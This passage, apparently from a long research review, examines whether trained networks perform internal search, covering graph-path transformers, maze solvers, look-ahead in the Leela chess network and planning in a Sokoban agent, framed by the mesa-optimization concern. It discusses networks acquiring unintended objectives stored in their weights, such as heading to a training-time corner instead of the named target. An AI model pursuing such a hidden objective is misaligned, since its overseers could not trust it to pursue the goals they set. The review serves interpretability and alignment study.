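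For longer paths, the network also builds partial chains at other positions, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. The content of these positions, such as commas, is useless or already copied elsewhere. Suppose the path runs from 1 to 8 in order. By layer 4, the final position holds 8, 7, 6 and 5, and a register token that started from 5 holds 5, 4, 3 and 2. The final position can then copy that whole chain at once. A probe decoded these partial chains with a score of 0.93. Replacing the register tokens' activations after layer 4 had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little on paths of five, but it considerably worsened performance on longer ones.

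The partial chains do not fully explain the results on long paths. In its last two layers, the network also raises the probability of the current node's children and lowers the probability of leaves. This is a sensible guess when the goal is far away, since a path cannot continue past a leaf. The detailed analysis covers only prompts that list edges from the leaves up to the root, although preliminary checks suggested similar mechanisms for other orders.

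### Extending reachable sets at every vertex

In a general graph, a vertex can have several edges leading into it, so working backward from the goal may involve choices too. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues studied this harder case in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), using directed graphs without cycles. The network had to give the next vertex on any path from a start to a goal. They measured difficulty by look-ahead, the number of steps a network must search before it can tell the right branch from the others. If the route to the goal is twelve steps long but the only other branch ends after three, the look-ahead is three, because the network can rule out the shorter branch by following it to its end.

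Accuracy depended heavily on the training data. Ordinary random graphs rarely need more than one or two steps of look-ahead. A 6-layer network trained on them was 93 percent accurate at a look-ahead of four but only 26 percent at five, according to the results of Saparov and colleagues. Another network of the same size trained on graphs with evenly distributed look-aheads, built so that simple heuristics would not work. It was nearly perfect at every look-ahead up to 20, the maximum for its graphs of up to 41 vertices. This fits a point about the 2019 argument, that search has less of an advantage when one rule of thumb works across many situations.

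To find the algorithm, the researchers changed attention weights one at a time and noted which changes affected the answer. They then altered vertex names and positions in the input to see what information each important attention step depended on. The resulting diagrams suggested that the network works on all vertices in parallel, computing for each one a set of vertices reachable from it. Each layer merges sets that overlap.

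In a chain from vertex 1 to vertex 9, the first layer can record that 2 is reachable from 1, 3 from 2, and so on. The second layer can then add the set of vertices reachable from 2 to the set for 1, which extends it to 3. The third layer adds the set for 3, which by then extends to 5, and the fourth adds the set for 5, which extends to 9. The distance covered doubles with each layer, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, so the number of vertices covered can grow exponentially with depth. Climbing one edge per layer would instead take eight layers after the goal is in place.

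Saparov and colleagues found an unbroken series of such merges in 92 to 99 percent of examples, depending on the look-ahead, compared with at most 5 percent for an untrained network. The trained network did not always merge the largest sets it could. It had more layers than its graphs required, so training did not require it to. This may be why another network, trained on look-aheads of up to 12, was 96 percent accurate at 14 but close to 50 percent from 17 on. Although the procedure doubles its reach in principle, it had adapted to the distances in the training data. The researchers add that the network may also use other algorithms or heuristics.

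### Why larger graphs and larger networks caused trouble

The same researchers then trained 8-layer networks on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random initializations for each size. The share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs approached 50 vertices. Eight layers are more than enough for such distances when each layer doubles the search distance, so the networks could represent the algorithm, but training rarely found it.

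This explains why adding parameters did not help. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, networks with 0.9 million to 60 million parameters all tended to get stuck initially at a poor solution. Larger networks reached that plateau sooner, but size had no visible relation to how much training they needed to get past it.

This evidence does not fully support the paper's conclusion that future transformers will not solve search with standard training. Its graph-size experiments stopped at 236 million examples, about a quarter of what the successful 41-vertex network had received, and 60 million parameters is tiny for a language model. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might learn to search, or that a curriculum of gradually harder problems might help.

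*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific reason for such failures. The networks had to identify which pairs of nodes in an undirected graph are connected. The paper proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve this task when connected nodes are at most 3^L steps apart (nine steps for two layers), and that with nonnegative weights it cannot do so for every graph beyond that limit.

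They then trained an ordinary 2-layer transformer on random graphs of 20 nodes. It was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but it failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains, even though no two connected nodes in those graphs are more than nine steps apart. The training data had included graphs beyond the limit, where the correct algorithm cannot connect distant nodes, so gradient descent strengthened the shortcut of predicting a connection between any two nodes that have many edges. Training only on graphs within the limit removed most of the problem, and the network then generalized to the chains. However, networks trained only on short distances failed on longer ones.

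This result shows that a few features of a network's data can keep it from learning search, and that a high score on familiar graphs is weak evidence that it has learned the algorithm. The result may not explain what happened to Saparov's networks, which had enough layers for their graphs. The shape of the graph also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids and poor generalization on disconnected chains. It suggests this is because a network can place the nodes of a grid in a low-dimensional space and infer connections from their locations, which would not require search.

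### The maze project

In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (2023), tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues from the AI Safety Camp research program planned to study mesa-optimization by training small transformers on mazes and looking for internal search. They listed mechanisms they might find, including heads that attend to neighboring cells, the elimination of dead ends and the exploration of several paths in parallel. In the long run, they hoped to find a network's representation of the goal and change it, to see whether its path would lead somewhere else. They also thought it fairly plausible that the networks would learn no systematic search.

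A commenter, TurnTrout, objected that the post described a system finding "alternative objectives" without making clear whether the system was the network or the training process, or whether the objectives were represented inside the network. A team member replied that, for example, if the target was always in the top right corner during training, a network might learn to go to that corner instead of to the target. This is the same problem as the red doors in the 2019 paper.

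Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues published the project's first results in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023). The prompt lists the connections between cells, then the start and the target, and the network outputs the path. Their best network, with about 9.6 million parameters, produced the exact correct path in 82 percent of new 6×6 mazes. It reached the target in 99 percent, but 16 percent of its paths were invalid, for example because they crossed walls. In 7×7 mazes, larger than the densely connected mazes it had trained on, it reached the target 98 percent of the time, but only 30 percent of its paths were valid.

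The network may have learned to output the target before stopping because every training path ended there. The result could also mean that the network kept its goal but no longer represented the walls accurately, though the first explanation is simpler.

Linear probes could reconstruct most of the maze from a single token's activation in the network's second layer. In a smaller network trained on mazes without forks, the researchers found a head that mostly attended to cells one step away along an open path. All the evidence was correlational, and they did not find a circuit that chooses the path.

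A follow-up by some of the same people, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), showed that a network's internal map of the maze affects the path it writes. The two networks they studied solved 94 and 97 percent of mazes. Attention heads in the first layer gathered the two ends of each connection at the semicolon that follows it in the prompt, much as Brinkmann's network gathered edges. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to isolate features for individual connections, then switched those features on or off. The networks wrote paths as if the maze had changed, although adding a connection worked better than removing one. The networks could also handle more connections than their training mazes contained when the researchers added the extra ones by switching on features, but not when the prompt listed them.

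These interventions are good evidence that the networks use an internal map. The networks could be running a search over that map, but they could also be combining it with rules of thumb for which way to turn.

### Training on the steps of a search

In another group of studies, the network writes intermediate steps, so it has less to compute in each pass. Yang, Huang and colleagues proved in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) that a single layer is then enough for the tree task. The network first writes the path from the goal up to the root, then writes it in reverse. Because it can use the text it has already written, it doesn't need multiple layers for the climb, as Brinkmann's network did. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent trains one head to find the next node and another to signal the change of direction when the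 path reaches the root. The result extends to trees of other shapes and sizes, as long as the node names come from the same set as in training.

Ma and Sojoudi gave a similar result for graphs with cycles and dead ends in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026). They consider depth-first search, which keeps moving to unvisited vertices and goes back one step when it gets stuck. A transformer needs only two layers to do this. One head gives a high score to each unvisited child of the current vertex, and another gives a lower score to the vertex from which the search arrived, so the model backtracks only when there is no unvisited child. They prove that, with a fixed first layer, suitable starting weights and highly symmetric training data, training finds this solution, and that it works on every graph with the same number of vertices. They also construct deeper networks that check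 before each move whether the goal is nearby. A network with k layers checks up to 1 + 2^(k−3) steps away, which is 9 steps for six layers and 33 for eight.

These proofs cover idealized training. When Saparov and colleagues trained ordinary transformers to continue a depth-first search, three-layer models could learn the task at every graph size they tried, but it was still harder on larger graphs, and using larger networks did not reduce the compute needed to learn it.

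In all of these tasks, the prompt describes the entire graph. In *Transformers in the Dark* (2026), Kim, Zeng and colleagues instead had a network search a hidden tree, starting at the root. At each node it visits, the network sees the node's children and a noisy estimate of the reward below. It then chooses which unvisited node to try next, with a limited number of steps. A good strategy compares nodes by their estimated value but sometimes tries uncertain ones. The researchers showed that transformers can represent several known strategies and learn to imitate them, with some success on deeper trees and longer searches than in training. The language model Qwen3-8B, without special training, did about as well as choosing nodes at random, and its version with extended reasoning did worse. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on examples of search improved its performance.

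This task comes closest to the 2019 picture, in which a system ranks options by a score. But the environment supplies the scores and the training examples supply the strategy, so the result provides little evidence on whether search arises in models that aren't trained to do it.

### Whether computing reachability counts as search

Brinkmann's and Saparov's networks are more informative on that point because they were trained only on correct next steps, without being shown an algorithm. The remaining question is whether they learned search in the 2019 sense, which requires options and an objective that ranks them.

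Brinkmann's network is a poor fit for learned optimization because, on a tree, the chain upward from the goal has no forks, so there are no alternatives to reject. In the worked example, nodes 3, 5 and 6 never enter the main chain. Ma and Sojoudi make the same point about trees in general, that they largely remove the need for genuine search. The part of the network that most resembles a ranking of candidates is its fallback heuristic, which favors children that are not leaves, regardless of the goal.

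The case for Saparov's network is stronger. It computes reachable sets for vertices that turn out to be irrelevant, and a computer scientist would call this systematic exploration of a graph "search". One can also describe the final choice as a ranking in which a neighboring vertex scores 1 if its set contains the goal and 0 otherwise, which satisfies a literal reading of the definition.

This objective is minimal, though. The sets are the same whatever the goal is, so most of the work resembles filling in a table, and the goal only determines which entry to read. Any path to the goal counts as correct, so the network never has to prefer one successful route to another. In chess, by contrast, several legal continuations may be playable and one of them better. A stricter version of the graph task would give edges different lengths and require the shortest route. Researchers could then test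 whether changing an internal estimate of a route's length changes the network's choice.

The goal comes from the prompt. Brinkmann's network represents it internally, since a probe could decode it perfectly at the final position after one layer, but replacing one token in the prompt gives the network a different goal. The weights contain a method for reaching whichever node the prompt names. Under the 2019 definition, "reach the named node" could still be a mesa-objective, but the 2019 concern was about unintended objectives stored in the weights. The maze team's corner example would test for one, because only a network with a goal of its own would keep going to the corner after the prompt named another cell.

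## Look-ahead in a chess-playing transformer

Unlike the path-finding tasks, chess requires a player to choose the best of several workable plans on almost every move. In the 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues guessed that an ordinary network trained to play chess well "plausibly would have to learn to internally perform something like a tree search", which would make it a mesa-optimizer. The alternative they described was a network of highly tuned heuristics.

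Some networks now play strong chess in a single forward pass, and researchers have found good evidence of look-ahead in one of them. Look-ahead means using representations of future moves to choose the current one. Search would also require the network to compare several lines of play.

### A strong player with its search switched off

Most of the evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. The full engine combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that explores possible continuations, mainly the promising ones. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. To study what the network does by itself, researchers switch off the tree search and use only the policy.

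Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has one position for each of the board's 64 squares, and any position can attend to any other. To score a move, the network uses only the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that the network might also store information about future moves at the squares those moves involve.

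Leela is still a strong player without its tree search. In a tournament run by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, a Leela policy network alone earned a rating of 2292, compared with 2858 for Leela with 400 search simulations per move. They also trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the engine Stockfish's evaluation of each move. It earned 2299 in the same tournament and 2895 in fast games against people online, which is grandmaster level. Memorized positions cannot explain this strength, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

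These results do not confirm the 2019 guess, because both networks learned from the results of search. Leela's policy learns to match how often a tree search visited each move, and Stockfish used the equivalent of 8,864 days of computation to label the data for Ruoss and colleagues' network. Nobody showed either network the steps of a search, so finding a search process inside one would still be a discovery. But the labels contained the answers that search gives, which should make good heuristics much easier to learn. Ruoss and colleagues also gave their network one legal move at a time and had an ordinary program pick the highest score, so part of the comparison between moves took place outside the network.

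A complete search would not fit inside a network like Leela. With about 30 legal moves per position, there are roughly 27,000 sequences of three half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side), and any internal search would have to ignore nearly all of them. Extra layers could let a network perform more steps, but Ruoss and colleagues found that 32 layers did no better than 16 when the total number of parameters stayed the same.

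### A knight sacrifice and the move after it

Simple heuristics are enough in many chess positions, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where such heuristics would probably fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a known best line. They kept a puzzle only if a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the player's moves at most a 10 percent probability, while Leela gave each at least 50 percent. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability, so that the line was more or less forced. This left 22,500 puzzles.

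In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move two half-moves later.

To test whether Leela's choice depended on that later move, the researchers used activation patching. This required a second, almost identical board on which the sacrifice was no longer good. A program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the original move to less than 10 percent but barely affected the small network's odds for it. From these, it chose the one that changed the small network's output least. The procedure was meant to avoid obvious changes, such as a new enemy pawn attacking the square where the knight lands. In the knight puzzle,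 the altered square was h6, on the file that the rook attacks from h4.

The researchers then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced the activation at one square in one layer with its value from the altered board. In an early layer, this had the largest effect at h6, where the boards differed. In the middle layers, the effect was largest at h4, where the rook would land two half-moves later. By the late layers, it was largest at g6, the destination of the move Leela was about to choose.

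The same pattern held across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the destination of the third half-move reduced the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88. Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so this reduction would lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Among squares other than the altered one and the destinations of the first and third half-moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would lower 50 percent to about 37 percent.

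Information about h4 has to reach g6 to affect the score of the knight move. One attention head in layer 12 (L12H12) often carries it there. When Jenner and colleagues zeroed the single attention weight connecting the two squares, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Leela also has heads that attend along the paths of particular pieces, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, which the network could use to work out what a piece would do after a future move. In the knight puzzle, for example, the rook heads could connect h4 to the squares a rook would attack from there. To test this, the researchers used puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third half-move. They stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of that half-move's destination,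 except to the square where the piece currently stood. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

A simple probe predicted the third half-move with 92 percent accuracy from activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a copy of Leela with random weights. The patching results show that Leela's output depends on the same squares.

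Sacrifices are overrepresented in the selected puzzles. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square where the player has just moved, compared with 47 percent in the original collection. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining puzzles, where zeroing L12H12's one special weight had a smaller effect than zeroing all the others. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They did not test whether Leela compares different lines, which they would call search.

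### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh half-moves. A probe could still find the destination square of the seventh half-move, though not much more accurately than on a random network, and patching that square had a small effect. Seven half-moves is probably close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

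The evidence was stronger in some types of position than in others. A future square mattered most when the opponent had just captured on the square of the player's previous move and the player then moved somewhere else, as in the knight puzzle. It mattered least when the player's next move was a capture on the square where the opponent had just moved. L12H12 was more important in lines that ended in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, in lines that did not. Leela seems to have specialized mechanisms for different situations, whereas a standard tree search expands every kind of move in the same way.

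Cruz then looked for signs that Leela considers alternatives. Only 609 of more than four million puzzles were suitable, meaning that Leela gave at least 30 percent probability to each of two first moves, and each move had a clear continuation that did not end in immediate checkmate. Patching the square of the third half-move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This is evidence that Leela represents future moves from more than one continuation.

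It is weaker evidence that Leela compares them. The network converts its scores into probabilities that must sum to one, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others. If two moves each have a probability of 50 percent, lowering the first move's score by 1 raises the second move's probability to 73 percent, even though the second move's score has not changed. Cruz found that L12H12 seemed to process the two lines independently.

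A newer Leela network also seems to process its candidate moves largely separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into sparse features and found the 100 that most affected each of its top two moves. On average, only 7 percent of the combined set was in the top 100 for both moves. In positions where the network clearly preferred one move, ablating a feature for one move strongly affected later features for the same move (67 percent on their measure) but barely affected those for the other (1.8 percent).

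An ordinary image classifier scores its labels in parallel and chooses the highest, so a network that does the same with chess moves isn't necessarily searching. None of the Leela studies has identified an internal estimate of how good the position is at the end of each line, so researchers cannot yet test whether raising that estimate for a rejected line would change the chosen move.

### Correct moves that later layers reject

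In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied how the preferred move changes from layer to layer in the network that Jenner and colleagues had used. They read out a move after each layer by removing the contributions of all later layers. Playing strength rose from a rating of 351 for the input alone to 993 after layer 5, but only to 1082 after layer 10. It then rose to 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 at the final output. The late improvement fits the patching results, since L12H12 passes information about future moves to the current move at about that depth.

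The preferred move changed across the layers. In one puzzle with a forced checkmate in two, it was first a queen move, then a capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and finally the correct knight sacrifice. This looks more like a series of increasingly sophisticated heuristics than a tree search that gets steadily deeper.

Sometimes a middle layer favored the correct move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" among the difficult positions. The look-ahead tests gave similar results on these puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller, and a probe could decode the third half-move with up to 79 percent accuracy. In 68 percent of cases, Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move. The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. When they changed the activations in layer 13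 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 72 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

The base objective does not explain the mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that generates Leela's training targets, the search gave the correct move an average of 93 percent of its visits.

This explanation is plausible, but the steering result alone does not prove it. The correct moves were mostly checks and captures, which the earlier layers tend to favor anyway, so a layer could sometimes favor the right move without working out the line. With the intervention, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, which recovering a lost answer cannot explain. The intervention may have made Leela more aggressive, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices. Head L12H12 provides better evidence. Zeroing a single weight in this head changed the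 second-to-last layer's first choice in 30 percent of the forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and where that layer had ranked the right move first.

Sandmann and colleagues used Leela's value output to evaluate the position after the correct move and the position after the move Leela chose. The correct move scored higher in 97 percent of forgotten puzzles. A search that looked one half-move ahead using this evaluation would therefore have ranked the correct move above Leela's choice in nearly all of these puzzles, so the policy does not reliably perform even this short search.

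Lin and colleagues describe an even simpler failure. In one position, White could checkmate in one move with the queen, but the newer network gave that move a probability of 29 percent and a pawn capture 36 percent. When they removed White's own pawn on g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 92 percent. A program that systematically checked every legal move for checkmate would find the queen move with or without that pawn.

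### How much pattern recognition can explain

Leela may play well because it has learned to recognize a huge number of patterns, including some that contain future moves. Chess players learn many patterns of this kind, such as giving up a knight near the king so that a pawn captures it and opens a file for the rook. Leela could have learned thousands of them, since it trained on a very large number of positions with moves chosen by search. The patching and probing results do not fit a cruder version of this explanation, in which the network reacts only to features of the current board and represents no future moves.

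To recognize the pattern in the knight puzzle, Leela would need to mark h4 as the square for checkmate and pass this information to g6, so that the sacrifice gets a high score. A probe could then decode the rook move, and patching the activations at h4 would disrupt the recognition. This still literally counts as look-ahead, because a representation of a future move affects the present one, but Leela would be recalling a familiar continuation rather than computing it.

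This version accounts for much of the evidence, including the different mechanisms for different types of position and the occasional missed checkmate. Using a small network to filter the puzzles does not rule it out, because Leela has almost 300 times as many parameters and could have learned more patterns. The comparison with random weights does not rule it out either, because a random network has learned no patterns. A more demanding baseline would be a trained network that plays reasonably well but fails these puzzles.

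Studies of other chess transformers give the explanation some indirect support. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that many features in Maia-3, a network trained to imitate human players, correspond to tactical patterns such as forks and pins and activate most strongly on the squares involved. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised the rating that Maia-3 was told to imitate from 700 to 2500 and found that its computation shifted toward deeper layers. If those layers looked further ahead, one might expect a larger shift for longer checkmates. Relative to the best other move in the same position, the extra shift was 0.15 layers for checkmate in one, 0.10 for checkmate in two and 0.12 for checkmate in three, with overlapping margins of error. For knight forks of the king and queen, it was 0.51. The type of move mattered more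 than the length of the line, though a network that imitates people may rely less on look-ahead than Leela does.

Some strong play also seems to come from knowledge that search does not easily provide. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report by Leela's developers, shows positions that their transformers judge correctly but top search-based engines misjudge. In one, the network finds the only move that reaches a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent cannot break through.

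The piece-movement heads are harder to explain as a fixed list of patterns. Leela seems to use the same heads across many positions to compute how a rook or knight could move from a square it has not reached yet. L12H12 carries information back from the fifth half-move as well as the third when the moves have a similar layout. A pattern recognizer made of such reusable parts is already partly a method for calculating lines. The disagreement is then about how freely the parts combine. A general procedure should handle combinations that never occurred in training, where a collection of patterns would often fail.

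There is very little evidence on this. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela's top two moves both led to checkmate in two by a line like the knight sacrifice, but found none in the Lichess collection and had to construct some by hand. Even in fairly simple ones, Leela sometimes chose neither checkmate. Such failures would be expected if Leela had learned a limited collection of patterns, but there are only a handful of examples. Cruz suggests testing chess with slightly different rules, and concedes that the existing results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

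Nearly all the evidence for look-ahead comes from tactical puzzles with one clearly winning line. In an ordinary position, several moves may be reasonable and the opponent may have several good replies, so there is no single correct future move for a probe to find. It is therefore unclear how much look-ahead contributes to most of Leela's moves. Nobody has traced the complete mechanism even in the puzzles, although researchers have come closer with a smaller network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban.

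## Planning in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban

Among game-playing networks, researchers have traced planning in most detail in one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It is a recurrent network rather than a transformer, so it carries a memory from one move to the next. Unlike the chess network Leela, it did not learn from moves chosen by a search program.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. One push can make a level unsolvable long before the player runs into the problem, which makes the game a popular test for planning programs. The levels in these studies mostly have four boxes, four targets and an 8×8 playable area.

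### A network that does better when it waits

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained the network by model-free reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for solving levels but gave it no model of the game's rules and no planning procedure. The network consists mainly of a stack of three layers, which runs three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers, one for every square of the level. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers at that square and its neighbors using small blocks of weights called kernels, which are the same for every square. The channels keep their contents between moves, and Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that this kind of memory would favor mesa-optimization.

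After a billion training steps, the network solved 99 percent of new levels from the standard set. ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN with a tree search built into its design, solved 57 percent. The network also handled levels with seven boxes, although it had trained only on levels with four.

The most suggestive result came when Guez and colleagues held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network processed the same image repeatedly before the first move. The agent then solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network without grid-shaped memory did not improve.

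Guez and colleagues defined planning by behavior, and counted this benefit from extra time as one of its signs. *Pacing outside the box* (2024), a post from the research organization FAR AI, went further and called the network a mesa-optimizer. A commenter asked how anyone could tell that the network used the extra time to search, rather than to extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network without memory would. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires search, so answering the question required examining the network's internals.

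### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) retrained the 1.29-million-parameter network and looked for plans in its activations. They defined a plan as a sequence of future actions and distinguished it from search, which also requires comparing several plans.

Their most useful linear probe was applied to one square at a time and predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever would. The probe correctly predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed the activations just enough to change the probe's predicted direction, then checked whether the agent's move changed to match. They did the same with three other probes.

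| What the probe predicts | Predictive score (out of 100) | Interventions that worked, average | Interventions that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

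The agent often resisted changes that would obviously trap a box, so the best-case column counts a success if at least one of the alternative directions worked.

The probe for the agent's own moves predicted them fairly well, but using it to intervene on the network had little effect on what the agent did. The network may still use this information, because the researchers changed the plan at only one square at a time, which left the old plan in place on all the others. Also, when the agent is pushing a box, the plan for the box largely determines where the agent walks.

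The box probe also helped explain why waiting improved performance. During the extra steps, the plan that the probe decoded became longer and more accurate. On levels that the network needed these steps to solve, skipping them led it to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the remaining boxes.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent often gained such time without being forced to wait. It walked in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Most of these detours began within the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps eliminated about three quarters of the early ones. On hard levels, the probe's score rose by 0.96 points per step during a detour, compared with 0.60 at similar moments in other games. The researchers also retrained the network with an option to wait, which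 carried a smaller penalty than moving. Waiting then replaced much of the circling, while the total time spent on the two stayed roughly constant.

These results are good evidence that training favored the detours because they give the network time to compute. They do not show that the network represents a decision to stall, and a probe for whether the agent was currently in a detour performed poorly.

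The 2024 study found plans but not search. The network outputs an estimate of its future reward, which the training algorithm uses. A probe could read this estimate almost perfectly from the activations as a whole, but the researchers could not find separate values for different plans. The waiting time a level required was also only weakly related to how many positions a standard search program had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

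### Steering the agent onto a longer route

At about the same time, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied their own copy of the network. They set three criteria for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted both much better from the network's activations than from the raw image of the board. Adding the activations of neighboring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store its plan for each square at the matching position in its memory.

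To see how plans form, the researchers drew the decoded pushes as arrows and watched them appear during the first few moves. Chains of arrows grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, many at the same time, until they joined. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from the start and the goal at once.

The evidence for evaluation is weaker. Sometimes the arrows first traced a short, impossible route, then changed to a longer one that worked. In other cases, the plan for a box switched to a different target. These examples fit a network that evaluates its plans, but they would also fit one that repairs blocked routes without scoring anything.

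For the third criterion, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its vector for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of levels, depending on the layer they changed. When the choice was about where to push a box, the agent pushed it along the long route in 56 to 81 percent of levels. Random changes of similar size succeeded in at most 34 percent.

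The results for walking seem to conflict with the 7 percent in the table above, but Bush and colleagues used simple, handmade levels, changed several squares at once and repeated most of the changes at every step. A representation's apparent causal influence can depend heavily on how thoroughly an experiment rewrites it.

### How the network builds a route

Neither study explained how the network produces its plans. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. They published a revised account as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026).

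They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels store future moves, and called these path channels. Most of the important ones each correspond to one direction. In a box-down channel, for example, a high number at a square means a box on that square will get pushed down. A route is represented by a trail of high numbers on neighboring squares, which switches channels wherever the route turns.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others the next 10 to 50. This allows two boxes to pass through the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and the second push then moves to the short-term channel.

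The network builds each route from both ends. Its first weights detect boxes and targets, and activate a few squares leading away from each box and back from each target. Kernels in the layers above then extend these fragments one square at a time. For example, one kernel for the box-right channel copies a high activation to the next square on the right, and another extends the route backward from the target. Other kernels make turns by passing activation to the channel for a different direction. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a route straight ahead, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it.

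Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a transition model, because they encode how a push changes a box's position. The network has no separate simulator that takes a whole board and a move and returns the next board. It mostly plans for each box separately.

Walls and targets stop a route by adding negative numbers to the path channels. The kernels that extend routes also carry these negative numbers backward, which weakens a blocked route all the way to its last junction. In one 20×20 level, a route growing backward from the target continued straight up through a junction, met a wall, turned, and met another wall. The negative numbers from the second wall spread back until the route that turned at the junction became stronger than the one that went straight, and the route that turned led to the solution.

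To test this explanation, the researchers made the negative numbers near the second wall positive, and the network then planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, in places where a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the weakening in 85 percent of cases in the long-term channels and 49 percent in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other functions.

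Once the network has a route for a box, the agent-movement channels copy it, shifted by one square to where the agent has to stand. They also compute the agent's path to the box. Another set of channels picks out the move at the agent's current square, spreads it across the grid and passes it to the output stage. After each move, the new image of the board cancels the completed part of the route.

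### One box with two equally good routes

Suppose a target lies below a box and to its right, with no walls in the way. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are the same length.

Both candidates appear in the path channels almost immediately, and the box-down and box-right channels have similar values at the box's square. The network therefore briefly holds both at once, which the 2024 study could not show.

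The two channels then compete. At each square, the kernels between short-term channels strengthen a direction already active and subtract from the others. In a made-up example, "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, and each update multiplies a channel's value by 1.5 and subtracts half of the other's. The values change as follows:

| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.52 | 0.48 |
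| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.14 | −0.14 |

A small difference soon becomes a clear choice. In the real network, other operations keep the values within limits, and "down" wins by the agent's second step. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels connecting the box-down and box-right channels, both routes stayed active, which shows that the competition causes the selection.

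"Down" wins because its kernel happens to reinforce it slightly more than the kernel for "right" reinforces "right", even though both routes are equally good. This is a harmless way to break a tie, but it shows that a route's strength can depend on something other than how good the route is.

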